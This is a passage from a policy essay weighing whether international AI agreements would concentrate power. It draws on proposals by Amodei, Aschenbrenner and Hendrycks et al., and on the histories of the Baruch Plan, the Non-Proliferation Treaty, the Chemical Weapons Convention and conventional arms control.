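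A coalition could impose limits more widely. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente" of democracies that would "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". More governments would share the decisions than under American export controls, but countries outside it would face a much stronger bloc. Katzke and Futerman object that announcing such an aim gives China and Russia a reason to attack before the coalition achieves it.

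Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted the United States to build a lead, use part of it to work on safety and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would wait while this happened, or that the United States could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable consequences. If the plan worked, it would end in an international agreement whose terms the United States had largely dictated.

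Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang instead proposed deterrence by sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A state that sought dominance through AI would have to expect its rivals to disable the project. If the threat worked, it would prevent a monopoly and leave several states developing AI. But each state able to carry out sabotage would decide for itself when a project had gone too far, and no neutral body or other state could veto its decision.

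Rendall and colleagues question whether the threat is believable. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and it is hard to imagine either the United States or China bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over work that still looked harmless. They think an attack becomes more likely if one side's AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself, but by then sabotage might have to succeed at the first attempt.

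### Whether a leader could reassure the others

A country that pulled ahead in AI might try to persuade its rivals that they had no need to attack. Patell and Guest set out ways for the United States to do this through "restraint" in how it uses AI. The United States could keep developing AI, but would bind itself not to threaten other states' survival.

A promise not to dominate rivals would prove little, because a country that planned to dominate them would make the same promise. Spending money to show good faith does not solve this if the country loses the money whatever it does later, because an aggressive country has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack, so it would spend the money too. In Patell and Guest's model, a penalty for breaking the promise can restrain even an aggressive country, but only if the penalty is at least as large as the country's entire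 gain from dominance.

The United States could keep many American AI chips in a country it does not control. American developers would use them remotely, and the host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. But a country with an overwhelming advantage might take the chips back by force, or be rich enough to do without them.

A restrained leader may also turn aggressive after a change of government. Suppose the rival would lose *c* in a preventive war and *V* if the leader later dominated it. The rival does better by attacking if the probability that a restrained leader turns aggressive is higher than *c*/*V*. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, that threshold is 10 per cent, and a single election could plausibly push the probability above it.

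The model assumes that the leader is certain to gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think it more realistic that rivals would be unsure whether such an advantage is possible and whether the United States would gain it or use it against them. Smaller gestures might then be enough to keep them from attacking. The paper therefore offers a leader some help if its advantage is in doubt, but much less if everyone expects it to win.

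Reassurance of this kind does not increase the number of AI developers, but some of the proposed measures would spread power within the United States. The Secretary of Defense can currently restrict information about certain secret weapons programmes to a few senior members and staff of congressional committees. Patell and Guest suggest ending that exception for weapons developed with AI, and requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against another state. These rules would make it a little harder for a small group to use an AI system against foreigners, and perhaps against Americans.

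### What an agreement would have to do to make things worse

An agreement that left only three developers would concentrate development compared with today's field, but not compared with a race that ended in one national project. Nobody knows which of these would happen without an agreement, so the comparison has to account for how likely each one is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that without an agreement one project would end up with all frontier compute with probability *q*, and that otherwise the largest developer would have 20 per cent. The largest developer's expected share is then 20 + 80*q* per cent. If an agreement would leave the largest developer with 40 per cent, it reduces expected concentration when *q* is above one in four. But if there is a one in ten chance that somebody captures the agreement's institutions and takes all the compute, the expected share under the agreement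 rises to 46 per cent, and *q* has to be above about one in three for the agreement to reduce expected concentration. Anyone who thinks a monopoly is far worse than these averages imply should worry more about both a race and a captured agreement.

Whether an agreement would concentrate decision-making power depends on the decision. The US government alone now decides which American chips China may buy, so a treaty that gave China a say would spread that power. But American and Chinese companies do not currently need a foreign government's approval for their next training run. An international body with the authority to approve training runs would concentrate decisions that separate companies and governments now make for themselves. Other countries have no vote on American chip policy today and would gain little from a treaty that only the US and China could change.

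Export controls already give the United States some enforcement power. An agreement that used the same controls to enforce jointly agreed rules would add little to that power and might limit it. The agreement would concentrate enforcement further if it also let a few governments inspect or shut down everyone else's data centres while no one else could do the same to theirs.

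## Nuclear weapons: the Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

At the start of 1946, the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, and its leaders disagreed about how long that would last. The State Department asked five consultants how to bring the technology under international control. David Lilienthal, who ran a government power company, chaired the group. Robert Oppenheimer had led the laboratory that built the bomb, and the other three were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) recommended that an international authority own or run every dangerous part of the atomic energy industry. Historians call it the Acheson–Lilienthal report because the group worked for a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official.

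### Why inspectors were not enough

The consultants first tried to make inspections work, but unanimously gave up on the approach. Under the usual proposal, countries would renounce the bomb, develop atomic energy only for peaceful purposes, and let international inspectors check that they complied.

The main problem was that peaceful and military nuclear programmes follow largely the same steps. A reactor that generates power can also make plutonium for bombs. Inspectors would have to work out what a government meant to do with its plutonium, and the government could change its mind after they left.

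Inspectors would also have to know as much about the technology as the people they were inspecting, because they could not look for a type of factory they didn't know existed. One large plant for enriching uranium (raising the share of the type that bombs need) would require about 300 inspectors. They would question staff of every rank, keep track of where scientists worked and see industrial secrets. Barnard and colleagues thought Americans would resent this as much as anyone. A country that suspected its rival of cheating would also have a strong reason to start its own secret programme.

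The plan would change what counted as a violation. A new Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, mine and refine them, run the dangerous plants and do all research on atomic explosives. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would break the agreement, whatever they said it was for, so inspectors would only have to find the mine.

This route to centralisation differs from Carlsmith's. He worries about assessors who learn a developer's secrets, whereas Barnard and colleagues wanted a single owner mainly because it would make inspection easier. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, a single owner would raise the chance of detecting cheating without revealing as much other information to inspectors. Draft AI agreements that reserve the largest training runs for a joint laboratory can simplify inspection in the same way, because any other run of that size is a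 violation even if its developer calls it harmless.

The Authority would have let countries and companies use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and operate some power stations under licence. Barnard and colleagues estimated that if atomic power became a large industry, about half of it would have to be an international monopoly and the rest could be open to competition. They also wanted to spread the Authority's plants across countries, so that no country would gain a large advantage if the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory. Carlsmith suggests, for a similar purpose, that states build data centres where their rivals could destroy them.

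The division between safe and dangerous work relied partly on the hope that scientists could "denature" reactor fuel, making it very hard to use in a bomb. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), other scientists criticised the idea soon after the report came out, and it has not worked in practice. Without denaturing, the Authority would have had to control more of the industry or accept more risk.

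Other governments could not judge the plan without some information that was still secret. Acheson's committee estimated that disclosing this information could save up to a year for a country otherwise able to build a bomb in five, though it doubted that any country besides Britain and Canada could work that fast. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than three and a half years after the committee's estimate.

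### What Baruch changed

President Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal at the United Nations. In his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), Baruch kept the Authority but added penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material and seizing one of the Authority's plants. He warned that a country that seized a plant might build a bomb within a year, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

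The UN Charter allowed punishment only if all five permanent members of the Security Council agreed, so the Soviet Union could have vetoed action against itself or an ally. Baruch wanted to remove this veto in atomic matters. He also proposed automatic penalties, which went much further than the Acheson–Lilienthal proposals (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

In another respect, Baruch's version was less centralised. The Authority could manage dangerous plants without owning them, and Zaidi and Dafoe say that he left mining and refining to private industry. He may have wanted to protect American companies. Between March and June, then, the American proposal changed to centralise development somewhat less and enforcement much more.

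The Soviet Union had reasons to object to both the plan's voting rules and its timing. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to the Soviet side, says that the Authority would have decided by majority vote and that the United States had the majority. This is easy to believe, because ten countries voted for the plan itself at the end of 1946 and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

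The timing also favoured Washington. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, but a survey of the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's, would come early. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that Moscow had only two cards to play, the secrecy of its atomic research and of its uranium supplies, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could have learned what it wanted and then abandoned the plan.

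The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse of the Baruch Plan. Countries would ban the bomb at once, destroy existing bombs within three months and punish violators under their own laws. The Security Council would oversee the agreement, and its permanent members would keep their vetoes. This would have left atomic industries under national control and enforcement power widely dispersed, but the United States would have had to disarm before it could be confident that anyone else was complying.

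The argument over the veto may have been a distraction. Wallace and others pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the other countries could respond as they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council's rules. But Baruch repeatedly told the American public that the veto issue was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each probably enough to produce it. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. Many American officials wanted to keep the American bomb, to defend Europe and because they thought it gave them leverage in negotiations. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. Better drafting and clearer thinking would probably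 not have saved the plan.

The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* reports that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks carefully, which is consistent with Soviet documents, though they did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. By mid-1946, American officials had also given up hope of an agreement, and both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

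Zaidi and Dafoe warn against generalising from one failed negotiation, and historians know less about the Soviet side than the American. They suggest that an agreement would have been easier if the two countries had been equally strong in both nuclear and conventional weapons, because each could then have given up something similar. They also suggest that an agreement might have followed if the Soviet Union had accepted a junior position, or if the United States had attacked the Soviet atomic programme. An agreement reached in either of these last two ways would have concentrated power more than anything Baruch proposed.

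The episode supports the first half of Carlsmith's argument, since distrust rather than a liking for monopolies led serious people to propose central ownership. But the same distrust stopped the proposal, and the two countries built separate arsenals. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. If AI rivals respond the same way, a plan for a single international project may be more likely to fail than to centralise anything.

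### The bargain of 1968

The UN dissolved its atomic commission in 1952. In 1957, governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear technology and inspects its use but does not own the industry. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post about the Baruch Plan and AI, suggests that limited enforcement may be far more practical than a monopoly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) shows that limited enforcement can also concentrate power.

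The treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, defines a "nuclear-weapon state" as a country that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members are non-nuclear-weapon states. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified because they had all tested bombs by the end of 1964. No other country can qualify unless the treaty is amended.

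- **Article I.** The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries to make them.
- **Article II.** The other members promise not to make or acquire them.
- **Article IV.** All members may develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and those able to help others should do so.
- **Article VI.** All members promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.

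Article II applies from the day a country joins, and inspectors can look for violations, but Article VI has no deadline or inspectors. The five nuclear-weapon states can therefore keep their weapons for decades and still claim to be complying.

Article III requires non-nuclear members to accept IAEA inspections. Inspectors compare a country's records with the nuclear material they find, and use cameras and seals to monitor the material between visits. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, the agency drew up a further, voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that sign it. The five nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only at the civil sites they offer.

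The power to change the rules is also unequal. An amendment needs the support of a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member that sits on the IAEA's governing board. If the board finds that a country has broken its obligations, it can report the case to the Security Council, where the same five countries have permanent seats and the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish.

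Enforcement has often bypassed these institutions. Israel, which never joined the treaty, bombed a secret reactor in Syria in 2007, and news reports in 2011 described cyberattacks on Iran's enrichment programme, as BlueDot recounts. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. A country's ability to enforce the ban on new nuclear weapons depends more on its air force, intelligence services and economic weight than on its vote at the IAEA.

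### Weapons, reactors and enrichment

The word "nuclear" covers industries with very different degrees of concentration.

| Technology | Who has it | Who may have it under the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Nine countries | The five recognised nuclear-weapon states |
| Power reactors | About 30 countries, with more than 400 reactors | Any member, with inspections for non-nuclear states |
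| Uranium enrichment | A dozen or so countries; four companies supply nearly all the commercial market | Any member, with inspections for non-nuclear states |

India, Israel and Pakistan have nuclear weapons but never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty does not limit the size of the five recognised arsenals, and Russia and the United States together hold nearly nine-tenths of the world's warheads.

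Power reactors are the least concentrated of the three technologies. Canada, Japan and South Korea all have large reactor fleets but no nuclear weapons. This is the most encouraging part of the nuclear record for anyone worried that an AI treaty would leave only a few countries able to use the technology.

Uranium enrichment is an awkward case because the same machines can make fuel for a power station or, if they run for longer, material for a bomb. The NPT does not reserve enrichment for particular countries, yet four companies dominate the commercial market: Russia's Rosatom, France's Orano, the China National Nuclear Corporation, and Urenco, which has British, Dutch and German owners. Enrichment plants are expensive, and a country with a few reactors can buy fuel more cheaply than it can make it.

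Exporters also restrict the spread of enrichment technology. After India tested a device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It now has 48 member governments, which agree by consensus on conditions for nuclear exports and are especially cautious about enrichment. BlueDot explains that without common rules, buyers would go to whichever exporter asked for the fewest safeguards.

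The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are not a treaty, and countries outside the group have no vote on them. Individual exporters can set stricter conditions. The United States, for example, sells nuclear technology only under agreements that require its partner to get American approval before enriching American-supplied material. Many countries therefore cannot easily exercise their right under Article IV without a supplier's permission. An AI treaty that left development open to everyone could become similarly restrictive if a few chip exporters set the conditions of sale.

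### Collusion between rivals

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) explains the regime as collusion between the superpowers. The United States and the Soviet Union competed with each other, but each would have lost influence if many more countries had acquired the bomb, so they cooperated to prevent that.

The history fits this. In August 1967, at the height of the Vietnam War, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Both were later founding members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States also pressed its own partners, including South Korea and Taiwan, to abandon work that could have led to nuclear weapons. It would have had less reason to do so if it had cared only about Soviet strength.

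This account complicates the claim that distrust causes concentration. The United States and the Soviet Union did not have to trust each other very much, because the treaty did not limit their arsenals or require them to show inspectors their weapons. The treaty was easy for them because most of its restrictions fell on other countries. A treaty between the United States and China that froze AI development everywhere else but left their own developers unrestricted might be easier to negotiate than one that restrained both, and it would do much more to concentrate power.

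But collusion does not have to hurt the countries outside the deal. While customers pay more when oil producers collude, a country may be safer when two superpowers stop its neighbour from getting the bomb, even if their motives are selfish. A judgement of the treaty has to consider what the other members got in return for promising not to acquire nuclear weapons.

### Paying others not to race

In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model an agreement in which the leader in a dangerous technology shares knowledge with countries that are behind so that they do not race to catch up. The NPT has this form, because members give up the bomb and can receive help with civil nuclear energy.

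An invented example shows why this might work. Suppose a country has a 20 per cent chance of building a weapon worth 100 points to it, and trying uses resources worth 10 points. Racing gains the country 10 points on average, so it races. If the leader offers civil technology worth 15 points on condition that the country stops, the country does better by accepting.

It could also accept the help and continue in secret. Suppose inspectors who catch it stop both the weapon and the help, so it only loses the 10 points it spent. If they miss it, it gets 25 points on average: 15 from the help and 20 from its chance of a weapon, minus the 10 it spent. It then does better by being honest only if inspectors would catch it at least 29 per cent of the time. If the civil technology also doubled its chance of building the weapon, they would have to catch it at least 55 per cent of the time.

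Sharing therefore works best when the shared knowledge is valuable in civil life but of little use for weapons. This is true of radioactive tracers for hospitals but not of enrichment machines. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 after a supplier misjudged how useful its assistance would be for weapons.

An agreement of this kind spreads the benefits of a technology while leaving its most powerful form with the leading states. Whether the exchange is fair depends on how much the other states receive and whether they could otherwise have caught up.

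### A permanent two-class order?

India refused to join the NPT because it considered the treaty discriminatory, and many members have complained that the five nuclear-weapon states have not honoured their commitment to pursue disarmament. The treaty originally had a 25-year term, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, so the others could no longer let it lapse if the five failed to disarm.

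The five have since given the critics plenty of evidence. In *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition*, Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025) reported that the United States and Russia had broken, left or suspended all but one of their arms control agreements, and that China was expanding its arsenal at an unprecedented rate. They also argued that nobody can force a nuclear-armed country to disarm. If they are right, Article VI depends on the five choosing to comply with it.

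Defenders of the treaty often respond by citing John F. Kennedy's 1960 warning that 10, 15 or 20 countries might be able to build nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. BlueDot contrasts this with the nine countries that have them today and adds that only three of those acquired them after the treaty took effect. South Africa dismantled its weapons, and three former Soviet republics gave up the ones they had inherited.

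The failure of Kennedy's prediction is weak evidence that the treaty worked, however, because the prediction had failed before the treaty existed. Only five countries had tested a bomb by the end of 1964, and the NPT opened for signature nearly four years later. The slower spread since 1970 is more relevant, but countries with little interest in the bomb were the most willing to sign.

The better reply is that members gained security from one another. A country that would build a bomb only if its neighbour did can more confidently go without one when the neighbour has also promised not to build one and inspectors are checking. Argentina and Brazil, which opened their nuclear plants to each other's inspectors, had joined the NPT by the end of the 1990s. Such countries accepted an inferior legal status, but they might otherwise have entered an expensive local arms race that left them less safe.

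The Non-Proliferation Treaty can make most members safer and still be unfair, and more countries building bombs would not make it fairer. A fixed term or a penalty for failing to disarm would have addressed the unfairness more directly, though the five recognised nuclear-weapon states might then have refused to sign.

### How much of the concentration came from the treaty?

The most obvious part of the concentration of nuclear power arose because some states had weapons before the NPT. The five recognised nuclear powers all had them before anyone signed the treaty, and six of today's nine nuclear-armed states had them before it took effect. The treaty gave five of those states legal recognition of a status they already held in practice.

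Cost and technical difficulty only partly explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons. Making the fissile material is still the hardest part of building a bomb, but most developed countries could do it, and North Korea managed despite being one of the world's poorest countries. Alliances probably matter more. NATO members and Japan can rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, so they have less reason to build their own. This also leaves them dependent on American decisions, so an alliance can limit the number of nuclear powers while concentrating power in one of them.

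Without the NPT, the superpowers would still have had reasons to restrain their allies, and exporters could still have demanded inspections, as some did before 1970. But they would have had to negotiate country by country, and every government would have known less about what its neighbours had promised. The treaty probably kept some countries from arming, but nobody can say how many, because an ally was often pressing the same countries not to arm.

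The treaty mostly preserved the existing concentration of nuclear weapons and made it harder for newcomers to reduce it. It more clearly concentrated the power to make decisions. Before 1970, no general rule stopped a country such as Sweden or Japan from deciding to build a bomb. Now nearly every country has given up that decision, and five have a permanent veto over changing the rule. The treaty may even have reduced concentration in the reactor business, because suppliers could sell reactors more widely once buyers had accepted inspections.

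### Where the comparison with AI fails

Some drafters of AI treaties have modelled them on the NPT, but the NPT relies on separating a technology's dangerous uses from its productive ones, which may not be possible with AI. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that international control is easier when people can make this separation reliably. A power station cannot destroy a city as a bomb can, but a general-purpose AI model that helps design medicines may also help design weapons, so a leader in AI that shared the model would also share much of the danger.

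Remote access partly solves this problem. A developer can let foreigners use a model without giving them the model itself, and can cut off a user who misuses it. The leaders could therefore share more of the benefits of AI than nuclear suppliers could share of nuclear technology, without passing on the means of production. But their customers would depend on them even more than a country that imports reactor fuel depends on its supplier, because that country can stockpile fuel.

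The amount of material that nuclear inspectors need to detect is also stable. For decades, the IAEA has treated 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out a bomb. If that amount fell as fast as the compute needed for a given AI capability falls at Carlsmith's rate of algorithmic progress, it would be about 140 grams after five years. Inspectors would need much greater powers to detect so little, or the agreement would have to restrict the research that was reducing the amount needed.

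The 1967 cut-off would be hard to copy as well. A nuclear test is a single event that other countries can usually detect, whereas AI developers improve their models gradually. Negotiators would have to choose a level of capability or compute that admitted a country to the privileged group. Governments that expected such a rule might race to qualify before the deadline.

Private companies would also have more at stake than they did with nuclear technology. Governments funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, when its commercial value was still uncertain, whereas AI is already a large business. A country that gave up frontier AI could lose income and jobs as well as military power, and an ally's promise of protection would not replace the income or jobs.

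The NPT also has no equivalent of greenlighting. IAEA inspectors check whether a country has diverted nuclear material, without having to judge whether the next generation of weapons is safe enough to build. The five nuclear-weapon states design new warheads without asking one another's permission. An AI agreement that let development continue in approved steps would need rivals to accept a shared judgement about whether each new step was safe enough. More than fifty years of the NPT provide almost no evidence of whether they would.

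## The Chemical Weapons Convention and other arms treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep a weapon that its other members may not build. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, sets the same rules for every member. Each promises never to develop, make, acquire or keep chemical weapons, and to destroy any it already has. The United States and Russia, which had by far the largest stocks, had to destroy theirs too.

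The convention leaves the chemical industry in national and private hands, and its preamble lists free trade in chemicals as an aim. Many ordinary products share ingredients with weapons. Ink makers use thiodiglycol, which is one step away from mustard gas, and plastics manufacturers use phosgene, which killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War. A similar overlap between civilian and military uses led Barnard and colleagues to give up on inspections in 1946, but the convention's drafters relied on them anyway. The risk was probably acceptable, because a hidden stock of nerve gas is unlikely to decide a war between great powers. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that gains less from cheating needs less monitoring.

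### Declarations and routine inspections

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. Members must first declare any weapons and weapons plants. They also report each year on sensitive chemicals and their locations, as FDD (2021), an American research institute, explains. Governments get much of this information from companies. In the United States, the *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* rest on a 1998 law that lets the government make private firms file declarations and admit inspectors.

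The treaty sorts the chemicals into three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with almost no peaceful use. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with wider industrial uses. An unlisted toxic chemical still counts as a weapon if somebody makes it for a prohibited purpose.

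Inspectors regularly visit declared sites to check the declarations, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a handbook for students. At many sites, an agreement with the host country sets in advance which areas inspectors may enter, which records they may read and how they will take samples.

### Challenge inspections

Routine visits cannot find a plant that nobody has declared, so the Chemical Weapons Convention's article on *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused country has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members (31) vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

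The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives an accused country at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive at its border. The country can then dispute the boundary of the site, but must let inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival. Someone hiding evidence could have about five days to remove it. To make this harder, inspectors record vehicles leaving the site, search some of them, and test the air and soil around the perimeter. They may not search people or private cars on the way out.

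No citizen of the accusing or accused country may join the team. The accuser may propose an observer, whom the host can refuse, but the final report will record the refusal. These rules partly address Carlsmith's worry about assessors who work for a rival, but they don't stop an inspector from a third country from passing information to a rival.

### What a host may cover up

Inspectors work under "managed access", which lets the host limit what they see at sensitive sites. The host can remove papers, log off computers and cover equipment. It can also restrict laboratory tests to checking whether a sample contains listed chemicals or their breakdown products. A company can then show that it isn't making nerve gas without disclosing the recipe for a new pesticide. This is close to Coe and Vaynman's ideal monitor, which reports only whether a state is complying.

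The host can also ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings instead of seeing them all. If inspectors may enter any five of a site's 20 buildings, and one building holds evidence, they have a 25 per cent chance of finding it. If three buildings hold evidence, the chance is about 60 per cent. The host does not know which five they will choose, so it would have to remove the evidence from every building to be sure they find none.

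A host that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is hiding nothing illegal. It might lift one corner of a cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway. It may not use secrecy to conceal a violation. In practice, the two sides have to negotiate, and the inspectors report how much access and cooperation they got.

Confidentiality rules also apply after the visit. Inspectors may not look for unrelated information, and they must not keep irrelevant material collected by accident. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, their report may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and the OPCW can make it less specific before other governments read it. Inspectors will still remember a production method they have seen, so these rules work best when they never need to see it, as is often the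 case when they are checking whether a particular chemical is present.

### Forty-one seats and no veto

Each member country has one vote in the OPCW's annual conference, which elects the Executive Council for two-year terms. *The Organization*, the article of the Chemical Weapons Convention that governs both bodies, divides the Council's seats by region and reserves some, "as a rule", for the countries with the largest chemical industries.

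| Region | Seats | For the largest chemical industries |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others, including the United States | 10 | 5 |
| Asia or Latin America and the Caribbean, in turn | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **41** | **16** |

So industrial powers have an advantage, but no country has a permanent seat or a veto. Important decisions need two-thirds of the members, or 28 votes, although the Council generally works by consensus, according to OPCW's *Executive Council*.

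Russia's size has done little to protect its place on the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It lost its seat by a single vote in 2023 and has failed to regain it in every election since. In November 2026 it received 46 votes, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026). Russia cannot be voted off the UN Security Council in this way, because its seat there is permanent.

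The Russian delegate complained that countries with the same military interests now hold more than a third of the seats, according to TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* (2026). If he is right, they have at least 14 seats, which is enough to block an important decision but only half the number needed to pass one. A system without vetoes can still favour the side with more allies. A great power that expected to lose such votes might never join an AI agreement with the same voting system.

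### The convention's record

Few arms treaties have required powerful countries to give up as much as the Chemical Weapons Convention. It has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026), and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined. Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to WFUNA, and the United States destroyed the last of that stockpile in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline.

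"Declared" is an important qualification, as Syria shows. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people. International investigators later found that its government had kept using chemical weapons. After that government fell, inspectors found a large quantity of undeclared weapons in May 2026 and confirmed in August that 42 aerial bombs had been destroyed, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). Syria had declared 26 sites, but according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2025), more than 100 others may have been involved in its chemical weapons programme.

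Britain accuses Russia of using a Novichok nerve agent in England in 2018, in an attack that led to the death of a British woman, Dawn Sturgess. The *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from Britain's Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, also blames Russia for poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and for using riot-control agents against Ukrainian troops. The convention allows police to use riot-control agents such as tear gas but bans their use in war. Russia denies breaking the treaty.

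No member is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection. The United States has repeatedly accused Iran of violations without requesting one. A government that requests one must explain its suspicion, which could expose its spies, and it will look foolish if inspectors find nothing. The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some cheating, but it did not deter Syria, and it weakens the longer members go without requesting one.

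Enforcement is much more concentrated than voting. The Council can recommend penalties, and it has to refer the gravest cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, where any of five countries can veto action. In 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the joint UN investigation into who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. The OPCW's members responded by voting 82 to 24 to let the organisation name the culprits itself. A majority could get around the veto to establish responsibility, but it could not force anyone to punish Syria.

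Large contributors also have power over the budget. The OPCW planned to suspend some of its work from 1 December 2026 because members had not paid about a quarter of its funding, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). Shorouk News' *طهران تتهم واشنطن بعرقلة عمل منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية* (2026) reports that the United States owed most of its annual share of about €17 million. A member loses its vote only when its arrears reach two full years of contributions, so a country can do a lot of damage before it loses any influence.

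### Nothing to approve

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans all chemical weapons, so the OPCW never has to decide whether a new one is safe enough to build. Its inspectors need to find out what a factory makes and whether anyone has diverted chemicals, and managed access is often enough for that.

Greenlighting would require laboratories to reveal more. If the convention allowed new incapacitating gases once experts had confirmed that they would not kill, the experts would need the formula, the dose, the trial results and the method of delivery, and a laboratory could hardly conceal any of these. Carlsmith identifies the same problem with safety cases, and the convention avoids it by banning the whole activity.

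But the fact that the convention doesn't approve new weapons cannot be the whole explanation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't approve them either, and it still has two classes of members. The convention avoided those classes because its ban covers everyone. It also helped that the chemical industry was already spread across many countries and companies, and that generals did not think chemical weapons essential when they had nuclear or precise conventional ones. We cannot tell from a single treaty which of these mattered most.

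A universal ban also has to be verified and kept up to date. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 applies to every member equally, but it has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret programme. New technology can also make a list of banned items out of date. The OPCW's members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention only in 2019, the year after the attack in England, although the convention's general ban already covered their use as weapons.

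Like the chemical weapons ban, a complete halt to frontier AI would not require anyone to assess the next step. Inspectors would still have to tell forbidden AI from permitted AI, and developers would have much more to lose than chemical companies did. The convention offers useful inspection methods for a slowdown with approved stages, but no example of rivals jointly approving anything.

### Why the strong usually stay strong

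The chemical weapons ban was unusual in reducing the largest arsenals to the same level as everyone else's. *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, examines 29 agreements between rival European powers or blocs from 1919 to 2015. The agreements limited conventional forces (broadly, those without nuclear, chemical or biological weapons) or kept troops out of particular areas. They include ceasefires, treaties negotiated in peacetime, and peace terms that victors imposed on defeated countries.

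Lippert compared the balance of forces before each agreement with the balance the agreement allowed. Where an agreement gave no numbers, he used an index of national power or the battle lines. The balance stayed the same in 22 of the 29 cases. In the other seven, the stronger side accepted a smaller advantage or, in three cases, equality, but it never became the weaker side.

He expected a strong state to give ground mainly when it was short of money, especially if it also thought the world was fairly peaceful and the existing balance dangerous. In the four cases where all three conditions held, the stronger side did give ground:

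- **The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.** Britain accepted a battle fleet no larger than the American one.
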